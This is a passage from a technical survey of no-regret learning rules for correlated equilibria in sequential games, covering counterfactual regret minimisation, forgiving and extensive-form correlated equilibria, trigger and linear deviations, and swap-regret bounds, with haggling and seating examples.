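For the buyer in the four-round haggle, with payoffs between 0 and 1, this guarantees a regret below 0.1 after 180,000 episodes. A learner that weighs whole strategies needs only about 8,300 episodes, but it must update a billion numbers in each one. The bound is loose because it treats every information set as if the seller led the buyer there in every episode. A single episode can produce only one sequence of prices, and allowing for this reduces the 180,000 episodes to about 21,000. Zinkevich and colleagues tighten the bound for poker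 in a similar way. Dividing the cards more finely does not weaken their bound, because the probabilities of the different deals add up to one.

The method was tested on two-player limit Texas hold'em. Grouping similar hands reduced the game from about 9 × 10¹⁷ states to 1.65 × 10¹², with 57 million information sets. Two learners played two billion episodes against each other, which took four processors less than 14 days. Within the simplified game, a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds. The strategy approximates a Nash equilibrium of the simplified game because two-player poker is zero-sum. In other games, the same regret bound guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

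### A regret for every signal history

Hugh Zhang's learning rule keeps separate regrets for each signal history, because the gains from deviating can depend on earlier recommendations. In the extended matching pennies game, for example, a player told to aim for a match can infer that the opponent will play tails. Using an internal-regret rule at each information set of the unchanged game tree would go beyond the coarse notion but miss such gains.

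No mediator takes part in the learning. The learner draws a complete strategy for each episode, and the actions in that strategy serve as its recommendations. Let s(t) be the joint strategy in episode t. Write u(I, b, s) for what the player who moves at I would earn by playing to reach I, choosing b there and then following s. As before, u(I, s) is the payoff from following s at I as well, and R(s, I) is 1 if the player could reach I by its own choices. The *counterfactual internal regret* for action b after signal history σ is

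C(I, σ, b) = (1/T) · Σ R(s(t), I) · [u(I, b, s(t)) − u(I, s(t))], where the sum is over the episodes in which s(t) gives the signal history σ at I.

(Hugh Zhang's printed definition leaves out the factor 1/T, but the proofs need it.) The signal history ends with the recommendation at I, so C compares b with one particular recommended action.

Collecting the episodes with the same joint strategy, as in the one-shot case, gives

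C(I, σ, b) = Σ z(s) · R(s, I) · [u(I, b, s) − u(I, s)],

where z is the empirical distribution of play and the sum covers the joint strategies that give σ at I. If all these regrets vanish, no player could have gained by changing a single action in response to what it had been told so far. The forgiving condition asks for more, because a deviation plan can change any number of actions.

### Why single-action changes are enough

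Hugh Zhang closes this gap with a version of the *one-shot deviation principle*, a standard tool for checking subgame perfection. Zhang claims that if no single-action change is profitable at any information set and signal history, then no deviation plan is profitable either.

Suppose instead that some deviation plan is profitable from some information set and signal history onwards. If a profitable plan also exists at a later information set and signal history, we move there and repeat. The tree is finite and perfect recall rules out loops, so the search ends at an information set I and signal history σ where some plan d is profitable but no plan is profitable at any later point.

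Let b be the action that d prescribes there. After playing b, the player does at least as well by following the recommendations as by continuing with d. So playing b once and then following the recommendations is also profitable. But this changes only a single action, so its being profitable contradicts the assumption.

The argument works only because the forgiving condition also applies to advice that a player receives after disobeying. The bad advice in the In or Out game passes every single-action test on the path of play, but it fails the forgiving condition at the second move, which the player can reach by ignoring the first recommendation.

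The gain from a whole plan is the sum of the gains from its separate changes, each weighted by how often the player would get to make that change. Many small regrets can therefore add up to a large one.

### One episode of the procedure

Before each episode, the learner draws a recommended action for every one of its information sets, working down the tree from the first move. By the time it reaches an information set I, it has drawn recommendations for the earlier information sets on the path to I. It then applies an internal-regret rule using only the past episodes in which it drew those same earlier recommendations. Each combination of an information set and a list of earlier recommendations is therefore a *local problem* with its own regrets.

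Hugh Zhang uses Hart and Mas-Colell's simple switching rule for these local problems, starting from the action the learner took the last time the same problem came up. If the problem has never come up before, the learner chooses arbitrarily.

The seating game shows one round of updates. Player 1 has three information sets: the choice of seats, the choice of event after normal seats, and the choice of event after an upgrade. Suppose player 1 draws normal seats, Y after normal seats, and X after an upgrade. Player 2 draws Y. They meet at Y in normal seats, and player 1 gets 2.

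| Information set | Signal history | Following pays | Alternative | Alternative pays | Regret added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | normal | 2 | upgrade | 0 | −2 |
| Event after normal seats | normal, Y | 2 | X | 0 | −2 |
| Event after an upgrade | normal, X | 0 | Y | 3 | +3 |

Upgrading would have given player 1 a payoff of 0, because its plan would then have sent it to X while player 2 was at Y. So player 1 does not yet regret its choice of seats. It does regret its plan for the event after an upgrade, even though it did not upgrade. If this was the first time that local problem came up, the average regret is 3. Payoffs are at most 3 and there are two actions, so the constant μ must exceed 6. With μ = 7, the next time player 1 draws normal seats, it will switch from X to Y in its plan for the event after an upgrade with probability 3/7. Once it has switched, upgrading would yield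 3 in an episode like this one. Regret about the seats then starts to grow, so corrections spread from the last moves of the game back to the first.

### The convergence proof

We still have to show that the regrets vanish in every local problem, including those that rarely come up. An episode *visits* a local problem if the player drew the relevant earlier recommendations and could have reached the information set. Only episodes that visit a local problem can add to that problem's regrets.

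Let B be the most regret that one episode can add. Suppose that N′ visits in a row would bring the average regret below some small ε with high probability. Hugh Zhang shows that

N = B · N′ / ε

episodes are enough when visits are irregular. After n episodes, with n larger than N, there are two possibilities. If fewer than N′ of them were visits, the total regret is at most B · N′, and dividing by n leaves less than ε. If there were at least N′ visits, the local rule has already brought the average over those visits below ε, and counting the remaining episodes as zeros can only lower it.

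For example, let B = 1, ε = 0.1 and N′ = 1,000, so that N = 10,000. A problem visited 600 times in 10,000 episodes has an average regret of at most 0.06, however badly the player chose. A problem visited 4,000 times has had more than the 1,000 visits the rule needs to bring average regret down to ε.

If this holds for every player in every local problem, the empirical distribution approaches the set of forgiving correlated equilibria. The proof establishes convergence in probability, which is slightly weaker than the convergence with probability one that Hart and Mas-Colell proved for one-shot games.

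### Which local rule the proof needs

The proof assumes that each local rule removes its regret whatever happens in the rest of the game. Hart and Mas-Colell proved this for their simple rule only when every player uses it in the same one-shot game. In a local problem, the other players' behaviour is instead the combined output of many local rules at many information sets, and it also affects which episodes count as visits. Hugh Zhang extends the procedure to games with chance moves on the grounds that regret-minimising rules work however the others play, but the simple rule does not have that guarantee.

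A later theorem in Cahn (2004), *General procedures leading to correlated equilibria*, partly fills the gap. It shows that a player who is the only one using the simple rule still ends up with no regret if the other players are not too sophisticated. This means that if the player changes one action in episode t, the probabilities of what the others do w episodes later change by at most f(w)/g(t), where g(t) grows without limit. Players who use the simple rule in a one-shot game satisfy this condition, because one episode among t has little effect on their average regrets. In a large tree, however, a local problem may have come up only three times in a million episodes, so one changed action can still have a large effect on what the rule does there next. Cahn's theorem therefore does not cover Hugh Zhang's procedure in general.

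Hart and Mas-Colell's second rule, flow balancing, is the safer choice. It requires only that opponents choose independently of the player's draw in the same episode. It takes little computation when each information set has few actions. With two actions, the player chooses each with probability proportional to the player's regret for not having switched to that action.

Even this rule does not quite fit, because its proof requires each action to have a single payoff in each episode, whether the player chooses the action or only considers it as a replacement. In Hugh Zhang's procedure the two payoffs can differ, because the action drawn at one information set becomes part of the signal history and so determines which local rules select the later moves. In the episode above, upgrading as a replacement would have paid player 1 nothing. If player 1 had drawn the upgrade, its choice of event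 would have come from a different local problem. That choice might have been Y, and upgrading would then have paid 3. The terms that cancel in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof no longer cancel here, and Hugh Zhang's proof does not address this. With the flow-balancing rule, the argument is complete only for information sets after which the player does not move again.

The procedure can be repaired by having the learner draw its action at each information set from a single distribution that does not depend on its earlier draws in the episode. The learner still keeps separate regrets for each signal history, but an action's expected payoff is now the same in both roles. To find the distribution at I, the learner weights the regrets of each local problem there by the current probability of drawing that problem's earlier recommendations, adds them, and balances the flows as before. The terms cancel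 again, and the regrets vanish at a rate of about 1/√T against any opponents.

### What a player must know

The procedure is uncoupled, and a player does not need to know how many other players there are. Hugh Zhang emphasises that a player needs to know only its own strategies and payoffs.

These payoffs include those of actions the agent did not take, at information sets it did not reach. A buyer that accepts the first price must still find out what it would have earned by refusing, which depends on the price the seller would have asked next. A programmer can compute this in a simulation from all the players' strategies, but in an actual negotiation the buyer never finds out unless the seller reveals its plans afterwards.

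In one-shot games, the reinforcement procedure of Hart and Mas-Colell avoids this requirement, but Hugh Zhang does not develop a version for game trees. Such a version would have to make each player try unpromising lines of play often enough to estimate the resulting payoffs.

### Memory and time

With two actions per move, a player at its twentieth decision may have received any of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) signal histories. These histories form 524,288 local problems, each with two possible current recommendations. An episode can visit only one of these problems at a given information set, so each must be visited separately.

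With perfect recall, a player at a given information set knows which actions it took to get there, so only one list of earlier recommendations is consistent with having obeyed them all. The other 524,287 lists arise only when the player has disobeyed at least one recommendation. The exponential growth therefore comes from continuing to advise players after they disobey.

Under the flow-balancing rule, with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, each visit to a local problem adds at most 1, on average, to the sum of its squared regret totals. After n visits, the expected sum of its two average regrets is therefore at most √(2/n), which falls to 0.1 after 200 visits. Visiting each of the 524,288 local problems 200 times takes about 105 million episodes in which the other players let the learner reach the problem's information set.

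This is consistent with the convergence proof, which uses the same N of 10,000 episodes for every local problem, because the proof averages regret over all episodes. A problem that comes up once in 524,288 episodes cannot have an average regret above 1/524,288, even if the player chooses at random whenever it arises. But a deviation plan can correct all 524,288 problems at once, and its gain is the sum of their regrets. That sum must therefore be small, which takes far longer than making each regret small.

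The haggling buyer has 2^(2r−1) local problems in round r, and the episodes are split among them. With the repaired rule, the buyer's expected total average regret after T episodes is at most k/√T, where k is the buyer's number of information sets.

| Rounds of haggling | Information sets | Local problems | Regrets to store | Episodes that guarantee total regret of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
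| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 | 84 | 19,600 |
| 4 | 30 | 170 | 340 | 90,000 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | about 733 billion | about 1.5 trillion | about 440 trillion |

In the four-round game, this procedure is far more practical than learning over whole strategies, which requires tracking about 10¹⁸ internal regrets and, by the bounds in the one-shot theory, trillions of episodes. The two methods have different targets, though, because a forgiving correlated equilibrium need not be an NFCE. In the twenty-round game, the procedure is infeasible in the worst case.

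The number of local problems in the haggle grows roughly with the square of the number of information sets, because the tree branches heavily. Hugh Zhang notes that the worst cases are very unbalanced trees. If the seller could ask only one price, the buyer would have 20 information sets in 20 rounds but more than a million local problems.

Memory need not be the limiting factor, because a player can wait until a local problem comes up before storing anything about it. Each episode involves at most one local problem per information set, so after N episodes in a game with M information sets, the player stores regrets for at most N · M local problems. In the twenty-round haggle, the seller's strategy allows only 20 of the buyer's information sets to be reached in any one episode, so 1,000 episodes produce regrets in at most 20,000 local problems. But a short run needs little memory only because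 most of the problems have not come up, and the player's plan for those is still arbitrary. Hugh Zhang calls the procedure efficient, which is accurate for the work done in each episode but does not imply that the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

### A variant that needs less memory

Hugh Zhang also gives a variant that stores only a polynomial number of regrets but reaches only EFCE. In an EFCE, a player who ignores advice receives no more of it, so the learner doesn't need to distinguish all the signal histories that could follow. Celli and colleagues independently found a similar rule in the same year.

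The variant treats information sets on and off the path of play differently:

- At an information set on the path, the player applies an internal-regret rule to the past episodes in which that set was also on the path.
- At an information set off the path, the player finds the last of its own earlier information sets that was on the path, and the action it chose there. It recalls the past episodes in which it left the path at the same place with the same action, and applies an external-regret rule to them, as in counterfactual regret minimisation.

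At its twentieth decision, the haggling buyer needs only 20 groups of episodes for each information set. One group contains the episodes in which the buyer reached that set, and each of the other 19 contains the episodes in which it accepted a price in a particular earlier round. The forgiving procedure would distinguish 524,288 groups.

This is enough because it bounds the player's *trigger regret*, which is the most the player could have gained by abandoning the plan from the moment it is told to play action a at information set I. The player first replaces a with another action after seeing the recommendation, so internal regret measures the gain from that replacement. The player then follows a fixed strategy without further advice, so external regret measures what that strategy gains, and the theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues splits this external regret into regrets at single information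 sets. The trigger regret is therefore at most the internal regret for a at I plus the sum of the counterfactual regrets at the later information sets, counting only episodes in which the player drew a at I. Each episode belongs to exactly one group at each information set off the path, so reducing one group's regret never interferes with another's.

In this variant, payoffs also depend on the player's own draw. The action drawn at I determines which group supplies the plan for the branches the player did not take, and therefore the payoffs those branches would have given. As before, drawing each action independently and weighting the regrets solves this problem.

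A player that uses only the on-path rule and plays arbitrarily elsewhere converges to an agent-form correlated equilibrium. Morrill and colleagues point out that standard policy-gradient methods, which make an agent's actions more likely when they lead to higher reward, are implicitly tied to the same single-action deviations. An agent trained this way may therefore miss gains that require two changes at once, as in In or Out.

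## Faster learning rules for weaker equilibria

Hugh Zhang's low-memory variant needs less storage because it ensures no regret against fewer deviations. The same trade-off applies to many other sets of deviations. A learner's designer can choose which deviations to cover, and that choice determines the resources learning requires and the kind of equilibrium that results.

### Regret against a chosen set of deviations

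A deviation φ turns any strategy x into another strategy φ(x). Let Φ be a set of such deviations, let x(t) be the player's strategy in episode t, and let u(t, x) be what the player would have earned in that episode with strategy x. After T episodes, the player's average *Φ-regret* is

max over φ in Φ of (1/T) · Σ [u(t, φ(x(t))) − u(t, x(t))], summing over the episodes.

Φ-regret is external regret when Φ contains only constant deviations, which replace every strategy with the same one, and internal regret when Φ contains the deviations that swap one action for another in a one-shot game. As before, if every player's Φ-regret vanishes, the record of play approaches the set of distributions from which no deviation in Φ is profitable.

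Geoffrey Gordon, Amy Greenwald and Casey Marks gave a general recipe for removing Φ-regret in 2008. It starts with an ordinary external-regret learner whose options are deviations instead of strategies. In each episode this learner proposes a deviation φ(t), usually a weighted mixture of many. The player then looks for a *fixed point*, a strategy that the proposed deviation leaves unchanged:

φ(t)(x(t)) = x(t).

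The player uses x(t) in that episode, and afterwards the learner finds out how well each deviation would have done when applied to x(t). The learner's external regret is

max over φ in Φ of Σ [u(t, φ(x(t))) − u(t, φ(t)(x(t)))].

Because x(t) is a fixed point, the last term equals u(t, x(t)), and the expression is T times the player's Φ-regret. If the expression's average over the T rounds goes to zero, so does the Φ-regret. Hart and Mas-Colell's flow-balancing rule is a special case in which the fixed point is the distribution that the switching probabilities leave unchanged.

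The recipe takes little computation when learning over Φ and finding a fixed point both do. In a game tree, the difficulty of each depends on how the learner represents a strategy. The *sequence form* uses one number for each action at each information set, which is the probability that the player makes all of its own moves up to and including that action. If the buyer refuses the first price with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, the entry for the second refusal is 0.2. The buyer in the four-round haggle needs 60 such numbers and a constant 1 for the start of the game, whereas a list of strategies would have a billion entries. Expected payoffs are also linear in these numbers, because the probability of each outcome is one of the player's entries multiplied by the probabilities of everyone else's moves.

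### One learner for each trigger

According to Celli, Farina and colleagues (2020), a central planner can compute an EFCE in polynomial time, but the known methods do not scale beyond toy games. Their paper, *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, gave the first uncoupled learning rule whose record of play converges to the set of EFCEs. The rule works much like Hugh Zhang's low-memory variant. They proved convergence in the limit but did not establish a rate.

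*Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021), an extended article by the same four researchers, gives the rate for a different rule built on the fixed-point recipe. Here Φ contains the *trigger deviations*, which are unprofitable in an EFCE. Each one applies when the plan reaches an information set I and prescribes a certain action a there, and it replaces the plan from I onwards with a continuation strategy y.

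In the sequence form, such a deviation takes the probability the player put on a at I and spreads it over the moves in y. This operation is linear in the player's strategy and, for a given strategy, also linear in y. Finding a good continuation for one trigger is therefore an ordinary external-regret problem on the part of the tree below I, and counterfactual regret minimisation already solves that problem.

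1. For every trigger, a separate copy of counterfactual regret minimisation proposes a continuation strategy.
2. One further external-regret learner assigns a weight to every trigger. The weights add up to one.
3. The weighted average of all these trigger deviations is the proposed deviation φ.
4. The player computes a strategy x with φ(x) = x, working down the tree from its first information set.
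5. The player draws a complete plan at random from x and plays it.
6. Each copy learns how its continuation would have done, and the weighting learner compares the triggers.

Step 4 is the least obvious. Farina and colleagues illustrate it with a small game, relabelled here. A player first chooses left or right and, if it chose right, then chooses up or down. Suppose the learners have put weight 1/2 on "instead of left, play right and then up" and weight 1/3 on "instead of right, play left". The remaining 1/6 is on a deviation that matters only after left.

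Let p be the probability of left. The proposed deviation moves p/2 from left to right and (1 − p)/3 from right to left. These flows are equal at p = 2/5, so the player goes left with probability 2/5 and right with probability 3/5. At the next information set, the player chooses between up and down. The first deviation, from left to right, adds 1/2 · 2/5 = 1/5 to the probability of up. The second, from right to left, removes a third of each action's probability. The probability of up therefore satisfies up = 1/5 + (2/3) · up, which gives 3/5. Down loses a third of its probability and receives nothing, so its probability must be zero, and a player who goes right always goes up.

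At each information set, the player solves only a small system with one unknown per action, because the results from higher up the tree are already fixed. The work per episode grows roughly with the square of the number of entries in the sequence form. The player also computes x before it draws a plan, so the payoffs the learners see do not depend on the draw. This avoids the problem that required a repair to Hugh Zhang's rule.

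The regret of the combined learner is at most the regret of the weighting learner plus the largest regret among the copies. With S entries in the sequence form and payoffs that range over D, that comes to at most 2DS√T over T episodes. Drawing a plan at random adds at most D√(8T ln(1/δ)), except with probability δ. If all n players use the rule and the game tree has H nodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the record after T episodes is an EFCE up to an error of

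D · (2H + √(8 ln(n/δ))) / √T.

For the buyer in the four-round haggle, with payoffs between 0 and 1, these bounds guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that trigger regret is below 0.1 after about 1.6 million episodes. The repaired forgiving rule has a better bound in that game, 90,000 episodes on average, even though it covers all corrections at once. The weaker target saves storage in longer games. In the twenty-round haggle, the trigger rule stores about 164 million numbers, while the forgiving rule stores about 1.5 trillion.

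In the 2020 paper, Celli and colleagues ran their first rule for up to 10,000 episodes on versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, the bidding card game Goofspiel and a Battleship game on a two-by-two grid, with 50 random seeds each. The error fell roughly as 1/T, much faster than the 1/√T rate later proved for the newer rule. The first rule converged most slowly on Battleship, which they took as a sign that equilibria spread over many joint plans are harder to find. On a Leduc game with more than 9,000 information sets, the rule came within 0.1 of a coarse correlated equilibrium in about nine hours on a 64-core machine. Earlier algorithms could not do so within 24 hours on a Leduc game with 1,200 information sets. These games are all small by the standards of negotiation.

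### Faster rates when every player uses the prescribed rule

A learner that adjusts its strategy in steps of size η has total regret of roughly 1/η + ηT over T rounds. The first term comes from moving slowly towards a good strategy, and the second from overreacting to payoffs that then change. Setting η = 1/√T balances the two and gives total regret of order √T. No learner can guarantee a lower order of regret against opponents who choose payoffs adversarially.

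Other learners are usually less hostile. If they also move in small steps, the payoffs in one episode are a good forecast of the payoffs in the next. An *optimistic* learner uses this forecast, and the second term in its regret bound becomes η times the sum of the squared changes in payoffs. When every player moves by about η per episode, payoffs also change by about η, so total regret is roughly 1/η + η³T. Setting η = T^(−1/4) makes total regret of order T^(1/4), so average regret falls as T^(−3/4). *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* proves this rate for EFCE.

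The difficult part of that proof is handling the fixed point, which can change a lot even when the proposed deviation barely changes. Suppose a deviation moves probability from left to right at a rate of 0.001 and back at a rate of 0.002. The fixed point puts 2/3 on left. Swapping the two rates changes each by only 0.001, but the fixed point then puts 1/3 on left. Directly extending earlier arguments gives a bound on these changes that grows exponentially with the size of the game, while the paper's finer analysis gives a polynomial bound.

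Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Near-Optimal Φ-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, reached an average of order log T / T. Their learners use a penalty based on logarithms, which keeps every number from changing by more than a small percentage per episode. This stops the fixed point from jumping, since the fixed point depends on the ratios of the flows. The rest of the argument is about how much the players move in total. Each player's regret has a bound of the form

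(log T) / η + η · (squared movement of the others) − (1/η) · (squared movement of the player itself),

leaving out constants that depend on the game. Now add these bounds over all players. For small η, the negative terms outweigh the middle ones. The bounds hold even if we count negative regret as zero, so the total cannot fall below zero, and the players' combined squared movement over all T episodes must be of order log T. Putting that back into the bound for one player shows that its regret is of order log T too.

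The table gives the number of episodes needed for an error of 0.0001 if we ignore all constants that depend on the game.

| Average trigger regret falls like | Condition on the other players | Episodes for an error of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | None | 100 million |
| T^(−3/4) | All run the prescribed rule | 215,000 |
| log T / T | All run the prescribed rule | 117,000 |

The condition in the middle column matters a great deal when different developers build the agents. The forecasts are good only if the other players also change their strategies slowly, and the cancellation needs the negative term from every player. An agent that meets an unknown opponent can rely on 1/√T at best. Anagnostides and colleagues note that their rule can easily be modified to keep this slower guarantee for a player even when the others try to minimise its payoff.

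Ignoring the constants also makes the fast rules' guarantees look stronger than they are. The bound of Anagnostides and colleagues multiplies log T / T by the number of players, the 3.5th power of the number of sequence-form entries, the number of possible endings and several other factors. In the four-round haggle, the product of these factors is about 80 billion, even if we set the remaining unspecified constant to 1. The bound then falls below 0.1 only after about 25 trillion episodes, compared with under two million for the slower rule.

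The rule seems to do better than that in practice. Anagnostides and colleagues tested it on three-player Kuhn poker, Goofspiel and Sheriff, a game in which a smuggler bargains with an inspector. Trigger regret appeared to grow like log T in all three. Versions of the same construction built from counterfactual regret minimisation sometimes had less regret over the episodes tested, but their regret grew faster in Goofspiel and Sheriff. The researchers used a hand-tuned step size of 1, thousands of times larger than the theorem allows, so the plots do not test the theorem directly. They recommend the new rule over those versions when high precision is needed.

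A player can also do less computation by aiming only for the coarse version of EFCE. Its deviations ignore the recommendation at the information set where they start, so the probability flowing into each action depends only on numbers already computed further up the tree, not on how the player splits probability among the actions at that information set. The player can therefore compute each entry of the fixed point with a single division instead of solving a system of equations.

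### Deviations that return to the advice

Trigger deviations never return to the plan, so they miss gains like player 1's in the seating game. Plain counterfactual regret minimisation covers some deviations that do return, but it misses others. In an earlier paper, Morrill and colleagues ran it on an extended version of Shapley's game, which is similar to rock-paper-scissors and in which learners tend to cycle. It was left with both causal regret (the missed gain from abandoning the plan at some point) and action regret (the missed gain from changing a single move).

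*Extensive-form regret minimisation*, which Morrill and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets the designer choose from a much larger family. Its *behavioural deviations* give a player three options at every information set:

- follow the recommendation without looking at it first,
- choose an action without ever seeing the recommendation,
- look at the recommendation and then choose.

The player remembers the recommendations it has followed or looked at, and its later choices may depend on them. A recommendation that it neither followed nor saw leaves a blank in its memory. Each restriction on the options reduces the number of possible memories. In a trigger deviation, for example, the player follows the plan up to the trigger, looks at one recommendation, and from then on chooses without looking.

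The algorithm runs a local learner at each information set, as counterfactual regret minimisation does, but keeps separate regrets for each memory that the allowed deviations can produce. It weights each episode by the probability that the player's strategy would have produced that memory, then balances the flows between actions. If the player looks at every recommendation, its memory is the full signal history, and the algorithm is essentially the repaired version of Hugh Zhang's rule.

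The full set of behavioural deviations is closely related to the forgiving notion. A distribution is an autonomous correlated equilibrium if no such deviation is profitable at the start of the game. Applying the same test from every information set that the player could have reached alone gives the forgiving notion. A deviator who sees all the recommendations can change its behaviour after only one signal history, so this wider test checks each history separately, as the forgiving condition requires. The computational burden is also the same, because the number of possible memories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

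To avoid that growth, Morrill and colleagues single out four families of *partial-sequence deviations*, in which a player follows the plan, departs from it for a stretch of moves, and then follows it again. In the seating game, such a deviation lets a player upgrade and still meet player 2. The original paper stated that these families also cover every deviation that abandons the plan for good, but MacQueen's counterexample led Morrill and colleagues to correct this claim as well. The claim holds only under observable sequential rationality, which applies the test from every information set onwards. The algorithm meets this stronger test, so the correction changes what the equilibrium notions imply but not the learning rule.

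Morrill and colleagues also compared different sets of deviations in benchmark games from OpenSpiel, a public collection of games for research on learning. Learners that guarded against stronger deviations typically performed better. The strongest partial-sequence family often did nearly as well as the full behavioural set in games small enough to run both. This pattern is empirical, and no theorem guarantees that a larger Φ raises a player's payoff, because regret is calculated with the other players' play held fixed.

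In the K-EFCE of *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, a player stops receiving recommendations after ignoring K of them, and the designer can adjust K. For a player with X information sets and A actions at each, the paper's learning rule needs on the order of X · A^K / ε² episodes to reach an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the length of the game. With two actions, raising K by one doubles this bound. In the twenty-round haggle, raising K from 1 to 20 would multiply it by about half a million.

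A second version of that paper's rule learns only from the payoffs the players receive, without information about what untried actions would have earned. Its bound is larger by a factor of A. At K = 1, it was the first rule shown to learn an EFCE efficiently from such limited feedback.

### Linear deviations

Trigger deviations are linear operations on the sequence form, so a natural goal is no regret against every linear operation that turns strategies into strategies. Anagnostides and colleagues expected their method to extend to this larger set. *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2023) showed that a player can achieve this goal with computation per episode polynomial in the size of the game tree. In a one-shot game, the linear deviations include every way of replacing actions with others, so the result is ordinary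 correlated equilibrium. In game trees, the resulting *linear correlated equilibrium* is stricter than EFCE.

*Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria in General Sequential Games* (Brian Hu Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2024) explains what such a deviator can do. The player interacts with the game and, at the same time, with a mediator that has sampled a plan for it. It can ask for the recommended action at any of its first information sets, whether or not it has reached that one. It can then ask about an information set that could follow that recommended action, and so on down the tree. The player decides when to ask, so it can finish its questions before making its first move.

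In the seating game, player 1 can ask about the seats and hear "normal", then ask about the event after normal seats and hear "Y". It acts only after hearing both answers, upgrading and going to Y. This deviation is linear in the sequence form, since it moves the probability on "normal, then Y" to "upgrade, then Y", and likewise for X. It is also profitable, so the distribution, although an EFCE, is not a linear correlated equilibrium.

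A forgiving equilibrium need not be a linear correlated equilibrium either. In the game with the secret coin, a linear deviator can ask for both recommendations before deciding on the bet, so it gains as much as a player who sees its whole plan at the start. Conversely, every NFCE is a linear correlated equilibrium, but the one with bad advice about the seats is not forgiving. A designer who cares about advice after mistakes would therefore choose a different learning rule from one who cares about players that look ahead.

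*Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2025) extended the efficient rules beyond game trees to any game in which players choose from a convex set and payoffs are linear in each player's own choice. Linear deviations are now the strongest class in wide use for which learning takes polynomial time in games this general.

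They still leave out strategies that combine recommendations from two branches. A seller in the haggle has one recommended price for a sound machine and another for a faulty one, and the two together may reveal more about the buyer's instructions than either price alone. The deviator can ask about only one of these branches, because its questions must follow a single path. Using both answers requires multiplying two entries of the sequence form, a degree-two operation.

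In *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), Brian Hu Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues let the player question k mediators who all hold the same plan. The number of episodes then grows like N^(O(k)) / ε², where N is the size of the sequence form. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent rises with each extra mediator. Finding an exact fixed point of a non-linear deviation is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, so they settle for one that holds on average. Starting from any strategy x(1), the player applies φ again and again to get x(2), x(3) and so on, and then plays one of the first L at random. The average change that φ makes to the chosen strategy is

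(x(L + 1) − x(1)) / L,

because all the terms in between cancel. Each entry of this is at most 1/L, so the player can make it as small as it likes without solving any equations.

Online gradient descent does better than its usual guarantee suggests. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) defines *proximal regret*, which lies strictly between external and swap regret, and proves that ordinary online gradient descent keeps it to order √T without a fixed-point step. In games with convex strategy sets, gradient descent therefore leads to an equilibrium stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium.

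## How hard full correlated equilibrium is to learn or compute in sequential games

Learners reach an NFCE, in which players see their whole plans in advance, only if their swap regret over complete strategies vanishes. Until 2023, every known learning rule that achieved this needed more episodes than the player has strategies. Many researchers suspected that no efficient method existed, and this suspicion helped motivate EFCE.

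Internal regret is no substitute, because it measures only the gain from replacing one strategy with another. A player that picks uniformly among a billion strategies uses each in about one episode in a billion, so replacing any single one gains almost nothing, and the player's internal regret is tiny even though it has learned nothing.

### Learners on several time scales

*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) independently introduced nearly the same learning rule. It needs only an ordinary external-regret learner. The rule runs d copies of that learner at different speeds for a total of M^d episodes, where M episodes are enough for the learner to bring its average external regret below δ.

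- The fastest copy updates after every episode and starts afresh every M episodes.
- The next copy keeps each strategy for M episodes, updates on the average payoffs from those episodes, and starts afresh every M² episodes.
- The slowest copy keeps each strategy for M^(d−1) episodes and never starts afresh.

In each episode the player mixes the copies' current strategies equally. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the player's average swap regret is at most δ + 1/d.

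To see why, number the copies from 0 (slowest) to d − 1 (fastest), and let R(i) be the average payoff of copy i. Divide the run into blocks of M^(d−i) episodes, and let S(i) be the average payoff from playing, in each block, the fixed strategy that was best there in hindsight. Copy i starts afresh with each of these blocks, so S(i) − R(i) is at most δ. It also keeps its strategy unchanged throughout each of the shorter blocks that define S(i + 1), so no replacement rule can raise its payoff above S(i + 1). The average swap regret is therefore at most

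(1/d) · Σ [S(i + 1) − R(i)] = (1/d) · Σ [S(i) − R(i)] + [S(d) − S(0)] / d ≤ δ + 1/d.

Replacing the strategies of copy i raises the payoff only if the best strategy in short blocks has a much higher payoff than the best one in long blocks. Payoffs are bounded, so this cannot happen on every time scale.

The number of strategies N affects only M, which is 4 ln N / δ² for a standard learner. Reaching an accuracy of ε takes (log N)^Õ(1/ε) episodes in total, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. In a game tree, the learner can run each episode without listing its strategies. So for any fixed ε, the time to find an approximate NFCE grows polynomially with the size of the game, with an exponent that rises with 1/ε.

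The buyer in the four-round haggle has 2³⁰ strategies, so ln N is about 20.8. For an average swap regret of 0.5, the shortest run uses three copies with δ = 1/6. M is then about 3,000, and the run lasts M³, or about 27 billion, episodes. A target of 0.1 takes twelve copies with δ = 1/60, so M is about 300,000 and the run lasts M¹² episodes. The table compares these figures with the classical bound for swap regret.

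| Average swap regret | Classical rule, four rounds | Several time scales, four rounds | Several time scales, twenty rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 360 billion | 27 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.25 | 1.4 trillion | 4 × 10²² | 7 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 0.1 | 8.9 trillion | 5 × 10⁶⁵ | 2 × 10¹¹⁹ |

In the four-round game, the new rule improves on the classical rule only at an accuracy of 0.5, which is half of everything at stake. In the twenty-round game, the classical rule would need so many episodes that the number has more than 631,000 digits. The new rule needs far fewer, but it is still unusable.

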